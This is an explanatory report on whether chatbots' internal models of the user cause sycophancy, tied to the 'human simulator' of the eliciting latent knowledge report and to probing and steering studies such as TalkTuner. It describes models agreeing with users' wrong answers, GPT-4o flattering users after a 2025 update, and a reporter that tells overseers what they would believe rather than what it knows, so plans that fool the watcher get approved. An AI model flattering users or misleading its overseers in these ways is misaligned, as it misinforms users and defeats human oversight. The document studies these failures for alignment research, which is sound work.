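# Language models' internal representations of the user, and whether they act as a human simulator

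## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT write their replies by predicting what comes next in the conversation. What users type in that conversation can reveal their rough age, their level of schooling, what they already think and what they hope to hear. Language models encode some of this information in their internal numbers. The term "user model" refers to that encoded information about the person, not to the language model itself. Chat assistants also tend to shift towards what the user believes, even when the user is wrong, which is a well-known failing called sycophancy. Whether the user model causes sycophancy is an open question.

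*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a multiple-choice science question with hydrogen at (B) and helium at (D). The model correctly picks helium. In a second run, the user asks the same question but adds "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model picks hydrogen. The added sentence contains no argument, and the first run shows that the model can find the right answer unaided.

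### Three explanations for one wrong answer

The most mundane explanation is copying. Language models readily repeat what appeared recently in the prompt, so the remark might raise the odds of "B" just by containing the letter, whoever wrote it and whatever they meant. If copying explained the whole effect, a sentence that endorses nothing, such as "One of the listed options is B", ought to work about as well. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) use that sentence as a control in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In Chen and colleagues' control, the user says the answer is "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars", which gives the model neither the letter nor the element's name to copy.

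The remark may instead work as evidence. People who volunteer an answer are often right, and an assistant has to take account of what its users say to be useful. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for this reading in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* In-context updating is their term for the ordinary way a model revises its answer based on the text in its context. They argue that sycophancy occurs when this process gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight. If so, the model treats the user as one source among many. A professor's claim should change the answer more than the user's does, a claim from someone who admits to being usually wrong should change it less, and whether the user will see the reply should make no difference.

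The remaining possibility is that the model computes what this particular user believes and bases its answer on that. The remark about (B) is then information about the user, and only incidentally about the elements. If the model works this way, its answer should lean towards the user's opinion even when the user never states it, provided the model can guess it.

All three could contribute to a single wrong answer. Distinguishing them matters because they call for different remedies. If the model gives too much weight to users' claims as evidence, crudely making it discount those claims will also make it worse at accepting good corrections. If the problem is a user model, a researcher might be able to read that user model, detect when an answer shifts towards it, and intervene there.

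### What counts as sycophancy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use "sycophancy" for a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. That definition assumes a motive, and whether models have that motive is part of what is in dispute. This report therefore uses the word for a shift in a model's answer towards what the user believes or wants, compared with the answer the same model gives without a cue about those beliefs or wants. Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, use nearly the same definition.

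A model that agrees with a user is not necessarily being sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives a small example in which a user says that 18 − 12 is 6 and asks the model about it, and the model answers 6. This is not sycophancy, because the model would have answered 6 anyway. It would be sycophancy if the user had said 5 and a model that can subtract had then answered 5.

The thin definition does not settle whether the shift was a mistake. A model should change its answer when a user spots a real error and explains it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore reserve the word for inappropriate agreement, where the context called for a correction or at least a qualification. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's change of answer with the change that Bayesian reasoning would justify given the same information. The choice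 of definition hardly matters in the helium case, because the belief is wrong, the user gives no reasons, and the model had the right answer beforehand.

Shifts also come in degrees, which a count of changed answers conceals. Yao and colleagues start from the model's lead, the gap between the log-probability of its own answer and that of the suggested one:

gap = log p(helium) − log p(hydrogen)

The push is the part of that lead which the remark takes away:

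push = gap without the remark − gap with the remark

The answer can flip to hydrogen only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose the gap is 3 and the push is 2. The model still answers helium, so the flip count doesn't change, but the odds of helium over hydrogen have dropped from about 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. A model that rarely flips may therefore be hard to influence, or it may have started with a large gap. Hassani and colleagues use the same kind of difference and call it "belief push".

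### What a user model might contain

The best-known use of the phrase "user model" is in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which looked inside a chatbot for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. These properties of the person are user attributes. Beliefs need separate treatment because the user may or may not have voiced them. A stated belief is one the user has written in the conversation, and an inferred belief is one the model attributes to the user that the user has not stated.

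*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contrasts a stated belief, "I believe climate change is a hoax", with an implied one, "Why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" A model might also infer a belief from the user's attributes, for instance by guessing their view of a tax from their job and home town. Any such guess can be wrong, so the model's revealed belief, meaning what it takes the user to be, may differ from the truth.

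Inferred beliefs are the better test. When the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)", copying, evidence and a user model all predict the same reply. When the user has written no such thing, there is no letter to repeat and much less of a claim to weigh. (A loaded question is an imperfect case, because the climate question presupposes that the experts lie, and a presupposition is still a claim. An opinion guessed from somebody's job is cleaner.)

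### How ratings can reward agreement

Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and most then use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give replies scores that predict those choices. In the last step, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the language model writes responses, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The human-rating part of this process favors true replies only to the extent that raters do.

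Training can amplify a slight preference among raters. In the standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences, the difference between two replies' reward scores equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose that raters choose a reply that agrees with a mistaken user over one that corrects the user 60 percent of the time. The agreeing reply then scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. In the idealised version of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse in their RLHF paper, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward replies. If the base model agrees with the mistaken user 10 percent of the time and β is 5, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 1.5^5, about 7.6, and the rate of agreement rises to about 46 percent. If raters instead preferred the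 correction 60 percent of the time, the same formula would lower the rate of agreement.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters would lean towards agreement. The agreeing reply can feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's misconception. The person or reward model that scores replies during training is called the evaluator, and it is often not the user. Sometimes, though, users are also evaluators. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, using an added reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered and validated people too much, and OpenAI thinks the added signal probably made this worse.

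Ratings are unlikely to be the full explanation, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three public collections of human preferences. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection but only 1.5 in another. The margin was often largest where the user deserved agreement. Yao and colleagues also found that base models, which have not yet been trained on human ratings, defer to claims in the prompt.

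### Four ways of looking inside

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, the openly available Meta model behind Chen and colleagues' dashboard, each list has 5,120 entries. At every layer, the list for the last token of "I believe the answer is (B)" reflects what the network has computed from the text so far.

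A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as the user's education, from a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on many conversations labelled with that property, record the activations, and fit one weight per activation value so that the weighted sum separates, say, college graduates from everyone else. They then test the probe on conversations they held back. None of this changes the language model itself.

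Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher picks a direction, in effect another list of 5,120 numbers, scales it to the desired strength, and adds it to the activations while the model writes its reply. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the dashboard's chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When its activations were steered towards "low socioeconomic status", it replied that no direct flights were available.

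Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves a component's activations during the Louvre prompt and pastes them over the same component's activations during the Colosseum prompt. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence names.

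For the helium question, patching can go in either direction. A researcher can paste activations from the run without the remark into the run with it. If the model then answers helium, the wrong answer depended on the activations that were replaced. The researcher can also paste in the other direction and see whether the model says hydrogen to a user who never mentioned it, which would show that the pasted activations are enough to produce the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions can give different results, partly because networks contain backup components that take over when a patch disrupts the usual ones. They also stress that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Adding "I believe the answer is (B)" introduces a letter, a claim and a person who holds it, so a researcher cannot tell from a patch across that pair alone which of the three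 changed the answer.

### Four claims

The idea that a user model drives sycophancy, and does so as a "human simulator", breaks into four claims.

1. Language models encode who the user is and what the user believes.
2. They use this encoding when they produce replies.
3. The encoding causes sycophantic answers.
4. In causing them, it plays the part of the human simulator.

Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the next. Even the claim about encoding can fail, because a probe that picks out college graduates may be responding only to long words. A classifier that saw only the text could do the same. That classifier's accuracy is called the text floor, and unless a probe beats it, we learn little about the model from the probe's score.

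A model may encode a property without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a probe can find a property with high accuracy even if later layers never use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) raises the same objection to probes for behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse in image models that count objects, where patching some activations changes the answer although probes recover little from them. A probe result therefore needs to be accompanied by steering or patching.

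A language model can also use its user model without that contributing to sycophancy. The user model might set the reading level of an explanation, or influence travel advice as in the Hawaii case, while agreement with wrong answers comes entirely from copying or over-weighted evidence.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the term "human simulator" for a system that answers questions with what a human would believe after seeing the same observations, even when its own computations support a different answer. A user model that only shifts answers towards opinions the user has written down would not make a system a human simulator, because a human simulator must also infer what the person would believe about things they haven't mentioned.

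## The human simulator in the eliciting latent knowledge report

Christiano and colleagues set their argument in the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and motors that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room on camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI system runs it. The system is built around a predictor, a neural network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, another model learns to reproduce their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

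A problem arises when the search finds actions that swap the diamond for a fake, or that let a robber hang a picture of it in front of the lens. The footage shows nothing wrong, so the plan gets a high rating. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage correctly without representing, somewhere in its activations, that a picture would be in front of the lens. The owner needs this information and can't get it from the footage.

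The natural fix is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the predictor's own computation of what is going on. Developers can't train the reporter on hard cases, because people would often label those wrongly. So they train it on easy ones, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to see, and hope that its answers stay truthful when the AI's plans are more sophisticated. Christiano writes in an earlier post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, that a large fraction of the optimists he has talked to share some version of this hope and expect to find a way to make models generalise honestly.

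### The machine's beliefs and the person's

To work out exactly how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows. An arrow from "robber enters" to "diamond moves" means that the probability of the second depends on the first. Given the values of some nodes, the net can be used to calculate probabilities for all the others. The predictor fixes the nodes for the early footage and the actions, infers the rest, and uses them to predict the later footage. A person watches all of the footage, then does the same kind of inference with different nodes.

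*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) acknowledges that no one expects a real neural network to be this tidy. Its method is to reject any training strategy that fails on even one conceivable predictor, however unlikely. The report therefore argues about what could happen and does not estimate how often trained systems turn out this way.

The two nets represent the world differently. A person might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator checks which points hold the diamond, sets the person's node to match, and answers from that node. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and runs the person's inference on them. It answers with what the person would conclude, even where that differs from what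 the person should believe.

Christiano wrote the two rules as formulas in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. In slightly simplified notation they are:

direct translator = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | footage)))

human simulator = Answer(q, P(s | footage))

Here q is the question, s′ is a possible history of the world in the machine's terms, and P′ gives the machine's probabilities. The unprimed s and P are the person's versions. The function c translates a machine history into a human one. The translator has to contain c and the simulator has to contain P, so the arguments about which of them is simpler depend on how c compares with P.

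### A theft at 95 percent and 2 percent

Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a film of the diamond, so fast that it happens between two camera frames. All the numbers that follow are invented. Before watching the footage, a person gives theft a 20 percent chance. They think a theft would leave the diamond looking undisturbed on camera only 8 percent of the time, whereas with no theft it would always look undisturbed. They watch, and see a diamond:

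person's probability of theft = (0.20 × 0.08) / (0.20 × 0.08 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 2 percent

The predictor's net includes the screen. Given the planned actions, it assigns theft a probability of 95 percent. The footage doesn't change this estimate, because the film guarantees the same footage whether or not the robber goes through with the theft.

When asked for the chance that the diamond is gone, a direct translator outputs 95 percent and a human simulator outputs 2 percent. The person believes exactly 2 percent, so the simulator has not miscalculated. But an owner who used the simulator to screen plans would approve this one, and the search would again favour plans that fool whoever is watching.

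In a second world with identical footage, nobody touched the diamond. Only the translator's answer changes, because everything the simulator works from is the same in both worlds. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of entries to a 2022 contest for solutions (ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge), uses such a pair of worlds to tell the reporters apart. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more between worlds like these. The review's objection was that a simulator could add random variation by using the predictor's internal state to choose among the stories a person would find plausible.

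### Why the labels don't settle it

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly its answers fit the labels. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to the label. The table shows this loss for the invented theft and for a second theft, in plain view, to which both reporters assign a probability of 99 percent.

| Case | Label | Loss of direct translator | Loss of human simulator |
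|---|---|---|---|
| Theft in plain view | stolen | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hidden theft, person fooled | not stolen | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| Hidden theft, true label from elsewhere | stolen | 0.05 | 3.91 |

Developers would like many cases of the last kind, but people who only watch the footage can't supply them, because they will mislabel any theft that fools them. A careful dataset therefore consists of cases of the first kind, where the two reporters have the same loss and the data doesn't determine which one training will find. A careless dataset also includes some cases of the second kind, which heavily favour the simulator.

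If learning worked like Bayesian updating, each label from a fooled human would multiply the odds in favour of the simulator by 0.98/0.05, or about 20. Five such labels would cancel a million-to-one initial preference for the translator. Christiano argues more generally in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that if developers keep collecting data, sometimes err, and do nothing clever about the errors, training ends up at the simulator however strongly it first favoured the translator.

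An earlier version of the idea appears in Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. To teach an AI what a strawberry is, one person places objects in front of a webcam, and another looks at the scene and presses a button to label it. Eliezer Yudkowsky worries, as Christiano and colleagues quote him, that the best possible predictor of the labels will always depend on what happens in the second person's head. That predictor learns what makes the person press the button, which is usually, but not always, a strawberry.

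Christiano and colleagues set labelling errors aside, which seems fair. They suggest several ways to reduce errors, such as penalising an answer only when it is clearly worse than some alternative, or training an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken. But none of these methods favours honest answering over the human simulator when every label is right. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that correct feedback can, in certain circumstances, give an AI agent an incentive to answer honestly. In the SmartVault's easy cases, though, correct feedback rewards the simulator as much as it rewards a model that answers honestly.

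Better labellers would rule out some human simulators but not all. Suppose one person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then supplies the label. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a human might think of, the operator may exploit number 9 while the watcher considers only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copies the watcher's reasoning then gets the label wrong. But one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, gets it right, and it will still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody understands. Giving people AI assistants to teach them more physics doesn't solve the problem, because a reporter could simulate the better-informed person. The "human" in "human simulator" can therefore be an idealised one who makes no ordinary mistakes, so such mistakes aren't the only possible evidence that a system is a simulator.

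Another version of the better-labeller idea includes the labeller's quality in the input. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model across a range of oversight quality, so that developers can later request the answer suited to an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar method in 2022, in which each label was tagged with how careful the labeller was. It objected that the model may learn how labels are produced at each level of care. If developers then request a level that never occurred in training, the most likely explanation for the tag may be an accident, and the model's answer may have little to do with the truth.

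### Penalties and how they fail

The two reporters may give the same answers in training but differ internally in a way that training can penalise. This approach, called regularisation, adds a term to the loss that grows with, for example, the size of the weights. Among reporters that answer equally well, training then tends to favour the one with the smaller penalty.

Penalising complexity might favour the translator over the simulator, but only while the translator's dictionary is smaller than the person's model of the world. The simulator has to contain that whole model, since almost any part of it might affect a conclusion, while the translator needs only the dictionary. The person's model has a fixed size, but the dictionary grows as the predictor describes the world at a finer scale. For a question about how many people are in a room, the dictionary entry for "person" is manageable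 if the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies. The entry gets longer with each step to molecules, atoms or fields, and eventually the dictionary is bigger than the person's entire model.

Christiano and colleagues check this on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. Their imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and describe the grid in terms of objects, such as one that drifts diagonally. A translator has to store the exact cell pattern of each object, so an object with twice as many cells takes twice as much storage. A simulator has to store how the objects behave, and the storage for that grows more slowly with object size, so the simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

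Penalising computation time works a little better. To answer even one question, the simulator must run the person's inference, whereas the translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. But this also fails if the predictor is big enough. With 10^13 nodes, almost any answer might require reading so many of them that the translator becomes slow, even if each read is quick. The simulator, meanwhile, needs little computation as long as the training questions don't require hard inference about the world. Some questions do, such as working out the message behind an encrypted text, but both reporters could fail to answer a question that hard, so it would favour neither. Eliciting Latent Knowledge treats this as the most hopeful of its failed proposals, because it can't rule out a cleverly chosen set of questions that would take the simulator much longer to answer than the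 honest translator.

The third penalty depends on when the predictor computes things. The predictor computes the footage last, or "downstream", and the simulator needs it because the person forms a belief by watching it. The translator can use earlier results. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later. A translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber took the diamond. A simulator also needs the predictor to compute the rip, which determines whether the person will find out. Developers could therefore penalize the reporter for its own computation plus all the computation behind every activation it reads, which should penalize the simulator more.

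Penalizing computation doesn't always favour an honest reporter, because working out what a person will believe can take less computation than working out what is true. Suppose a competent robber first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if it can be done unseen. The predictor works through events in order and uses one unit of computation per minute of events. The rigging happens in minute 2 and the theft, if it happens, in minute 10. It therefore takes two units to establish that the person will see a diamond, but ten to establish whether the diamond will still be there. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show that *either* the diamond is safe *or* the person will think so can answer "safe" after two units. In training, the labels are correct and a diamond that looks safe is safe, so this shortcut saves computation without causing errors,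 and the penalty favours this reporter even though it would miss the theft.

This example has been hard to overcome. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center, which produced the 2021 report, required every entry to handle cases where the person's belief becomes predictable before the truth does. It received 197 proposals. One group of proposals limited which of the predictor's activations a reporter may read. The versions that let the reporter choose those activations failed on a nearly identical robber example.

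Another idea is to compare answers across many inputs. Suppose that, according to the predictor, an innocent-looking action leads to camera tampering 49 percent of the time and to a successful defence of the diamond 1 percent of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about half of cases. A person who doesn't understand the action gives each explanation a 1 percent chance beforehand, and so considers them equally likely on seeing a safe-looking diamond. Over many runs, the simulator reports tampering 25 percent of the time and real safety 25 percent of the time, but both together only 0.5 percent of the time. Two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide about 6 percent of the time, so an auditor could look for this odd pattern. A reporter trained to look consistent could also learn to fake the missing coincidences, although Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this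 "very far from watertight".

### When the predictor already contains a model of people

A predictor that has to forecast scenes with people in them needs a complete model of how people reason. The reporter can reuse that model and add only a pointer to the right place in the predictor. This weakens the complexity argument, which counts the whole model as part of the simulator's complexity. Christiano and colleagues make this point in an appendix on weight-sharing, and say that if predictor and reporter train together, reuse seems "almost inevitable".

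*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* uses made-up numbers to compare the complexity of an honest reporter and a human simulator. It supposes that the model of the world, including people, takes a trillion bits to specify. An honest reporter takes another 10,000 bits, because it needs the whole dictionary between the machine's concepts and ordinary language. A human simulator takes another 1,000, because it only has to pick out what people will write down as the answer from the existing world model. A learner with a pure preference for simplicity halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so it would favour the simulator by a factor of 2^9,000. The honest reporter takes more bits because it has to specify the meaning of words a second time, even though the world model already contains people who know how to use them.

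If the human simulator can reuse parts of the predictor, it can be simpler than the direct translator even when the predictor is modest in size, whereas without reuse this seems to require an enormous predictor. A complexity penalty would then push training toward the simulator instead of away from it.

The 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* relies surprisingly little on the argument that a reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people. It explains that blocking access to that model wouldn't be enough, because the reporter could still build its own, and that might still be simpler than honestly translating what the predictor knows. The report aims to solve this harder problem, which also requires fewer assumptions. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano tries to show that training can favor simulation even without an existing model to reuse,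 though he admits that "the whole argument feels kind of shaky". The reuse argument is more useful to readers who want to know what existing systems do and don't need a guarantee for every conceivable system.

Language models seem to fit this description well. They first learn to predict what people write, which is hard to do well without some model of what writers know and think. This step is an inference, since the appendix is about predictors in general. Christiano and colleagues do remark that as language models become less comprehensible, it will be increasingly unclear whether their words explain their own beliefs or just predict what a human would say. Still, a reporter can refer to a general model of how people reason without adding much complexity, but running that model may take a lot of computation. The reporter avoids that computation only if the network, in making its own predictions,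 has already worked out what this particular person will conclude.

Reuse also makes activations harder to interpret. In an appendix on interpretability, Christiano and colleagues imagine finding a neuron that represents whether the diamond is in the room, and worry that it might instead mean "human thinks there is a diamond". A probe trained on cases that people labelled correctly has the same problem, because the two neurons fit the labels equally well, for the same reason that the two reporters do. They suggest that the neuron's relationships to other neurons might reveal which it is.

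Several contest entrants suggested a more direct approach, which is to look for the model of the person inside the reporter, for example by testing how little one has to change a reporter before it predicts human behaviour well. The Alignment Research Center answered that a reporter could contain a model of people too scrambled to adapt in this way, and still be simpler than a reporter that honestly translates the predictor's internal representations. This means the approach isn't guaranteed to work, but it is no reason to think that ordinary training scrambles anything. If existing models do simulate people, the part that does so may well be readable.

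### What a human simulator has to do

To use the definition as a test, we need to specify whose belief the simulator computes. In the training argument, it is the belief of the evaluator, who supplies the labels. Christiano and colleagues assume for simplicity that all humans share one Bayes net, so in the SmartVault example it makes no difference whether the same person labels, watches and asks. In a chat it can matter a great deal, because the user may believe something that no evaluator would. A system that answers with the user's belief fits the general definition, but the labelling argument alone doesn't explain why training would produce such a system.

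With that settled, a human simulator must do four things.

1. It must represent what the person has seen and what they know. In the vault this means the footage, the actions, and the person's understanding of cameras and robbers. Knowing that the person is forty and has a degree in chemistry would help only so far as it bears on those.

2. It must infer the belief that results. Nobody tells the simulator that the person puts theft at 2 percent. It gets there from the 20 percent and the 8 percent.

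3. It must answer from that belief. If the person's belief changes while the facts stay put, the answer should follow the belief. A network that computed the 2 percent and then answered from its own 95 percent would contain a model of the person without being a human simulator.

4. It must do this when the system knows better. Had the predictor also put theft at 2 percent, a direct translator would have given the same answer, and the error would have been honest ignorance. Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of "knows", but one sign they look for is a feature in the network that reliably tracks the fact and that helps the network do its own task because it tracks it. In the vault, that feature is whatever told the predictor about the screen.

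## Reading a user's age, gender, education and status from activations

Researchers looking for representations of the user in working chatbots began with simple facts such as age and gender. In 2023 Fernanda Viégas, a Harvard computer scientist and native Portuguese speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It suggested a suit and addressed her as a man. When she proposed a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. As Weaver recounts in *Inside the Black Box* (2025), Viégas and her collaborator Martin Wattenberg then wondered whether the system had an internal model of gender, and what else it might be inferring about the user.

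Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed in *The System Model and the User Model* that chatbots have dashboards, as cars do. One part would show what the network represents about itself, such as whether it is writing fiction, and the other what it represents about the user. They gave sycophancy as one reason for the second display. They distinguished a user model from "theory of mind", the ability to work out other people's mental states, because they expected the important parts of a user model to be more mundane, such as age or nationality.

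The essay was openly speculative, and Viégas and Wattenberg wrote that they had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system. They also pointed out that the switch to feminine forms proves little, because mentions of dresses and feminine grammar occur together in ordinary text. Even a giant Markov chain, which only tracks which words tend to follow others, would make the switch if it used enough of the preceding text.

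### Training the probes

Chen and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, built the dashboard a year later on LLaMa2Chat-13B. They found no suitable public collection of conversations labelled with facts about the user, which they needed to train probes, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat itself write 13,900 conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. In a typical instruction, they told the model that the user was male and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

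The labels covered four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three of socioeconomic status. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers conflated gender identity with sexual orientation. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 infer the attributes from the conversations. Its answers matched the intended label 88 percent of the time for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status, but it couldn't reliably infer education unless the user stated it.

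Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe. To train a reading probe for gender, they added "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of the conversation, as if the chatbot had started to say it, and read the activations at the last token. This probe therefore measures what the network computes when prompted to guess. For a control probe, they added nothing and read the activations at the last token of the user's final message, just before the chatbot replies, so it measures what is present in the activations without such a prompt.

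Both kinds use the same formula:

probability of "female" = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the activations, θ is the probe's weights, and σ maps the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. On conversations held back from training, the best reading probes scored between 0.94 (gender) and 0.98 (age), and the best control probes scored between 0.91 and 0.96.

Asking the chatbot outright worked much worse. When the researchers asked in the user's voice, the chatbot declined to guess the user's gender in 88 percent of conversations and guessed correctly in only 10 percent. In one example, the middle layers already favoured the correct gender, but the last two layers overrode that prediction.

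The researchers also tested the gender probes on human writing. They gave the chatbot five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users whose profile tags showed their gender. Without retraining, the reading probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5. The control probe reached 0.70. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probe did worse because its training included nothing like a request consisting of Reddit comments, whereas the reading probe's task was the same as before.

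### Changing the replies

To steer, Chen and colleagues added a probe's weights to the activations:

new activations = x + Nθ

They did this in layers 20 to 29 with a strength N of 8, for every token until the reply was complete. For each attribute they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, steered in opposite directions. They then used GPT-4 to pick which reply was aimed at, say, the female user. Random guessing would be right half the time.

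With control probes, GPT-4 chose correctly for every question about age and education, 97 percent of those about status, and 93 percent of those about gender. With reading probes, it chose correctly for 80 to 93 percent, depending on the attribute. So the probes that read an attribute more accurately were worse at changing it. One possible reason is that control probes were trained on activations recorded as the model prepared to answer many different requests. Chen and colleagues also found signs that pushing activations along the reading probe's direction moves them outside the range that real conversations produce.

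The steered replies differed in content and manner. When the user was set to limited education, the chatbot compared DNA to a book of instructions for building a living thing. When the user was set to upper class, it answered a question about cars with "Good day to you, sir/madam!" and recommended Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi. When the user was set to lower class, it named no brands and advised the user to think about budget. The chatbot recommended more expensive cars and apartments as the researchers strengthened the upper-class setting.

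### Nineteen people and a dashboard

The system, TalkTuner, displayed the four attributes beside the chat, with a confidence level for each. Users could also "pin" an attribute, which steered the chatbot towards it and regenerated the reply. Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used the chatbot to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They had a plain chat window for one task, a read-only dashboard for another and the full controls for the third.

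After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average. Eight of the nineteen participants said they were surprised that a user model existed or that it was so accurate. But the group was so uniform that showing "adult, female, college-educated" to everyone would have been right about 86 percent of the time, assuming that the two oldest participants were under 65. All nineteen had at least a college degree, eleven were women, and seventeen were between 18 and 34.

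Averaged over all turns, accuracy was also lower for women (58.6 percent) than for men (70.4 percent), though with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. The mistakes follow familiar stereotypes. The dashboard classified one woman as a man with little schooling after she asked for camping ideas, and another after she wrote "I don't own any dresses".

Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which the dashboard was wrong about the user but matched how the chatbot was treating them. One man, who had said nothing about his gender, saw the dashboard list him as female while the chatbot recommended dresses.

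Participants used the controls to test the chatbot. The man who had received the dresses asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his status to low, and got an eight-day trip. A woman who set her gender to male thought the answers improved, and said of the earlier ones that "it felt like there was an extra filter over it". Three participants reported longer or more detailed answers when they set themselves to male.

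Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly. Five were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy, some of them about targeted advertising. Most still wanted to see the dashboard, with an average rating of 6.1 out of 7.

### When the user says one thing and the topics suggest another

If the probes pick up stereotypes, the training conversations are a likely cause. A language model asked to write conversations that reveal a user's gender will often use stereotypes, so a probe trained on those conversations can't distinguish what users have said about themselves from what their hobbies suggest. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) made this criticism of the dashboard study and designed conversations that keep the two apart.

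The researchers used three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and wrote the user's side of every conversation from templates. The user opens with an introduction that either states an attribute ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or reveals none. The user then asks about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. These are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical of some group, like miso soup. The 14,000 conversations covered age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. The researchers trained their probes on the introductions alone and included a "no information" answer for users who had not identified themselves.

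When a user stated an attribute and then discussed neutral topics, the models largely retained it. Probe accuracy stayed above 90 percent to the end of the conversation on Llama, but fell to 67 percent for age on OLMo.

When users didn't state their race or gender, stereotypical topics still affected how the models represented them. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma classified 98.8 percent of users as Asian, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral topics. On Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent. The models rarely named the stereotyped group when asked directly for the user's race or gender. But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked Llama for a story about attending a festival of their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

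In the remaining conversations, the topics clashed with the user's stated identity. Llama's probe usually still matched the stated identity, although it assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. The topics had more effect on Gemma's probe. For some groups, including users who had said they were white or non-binary, it favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one by the end of the conversation. Gemma's answers also changed, with mentions of the stereotyped gender rising by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points when a user asked for gender-related advice.

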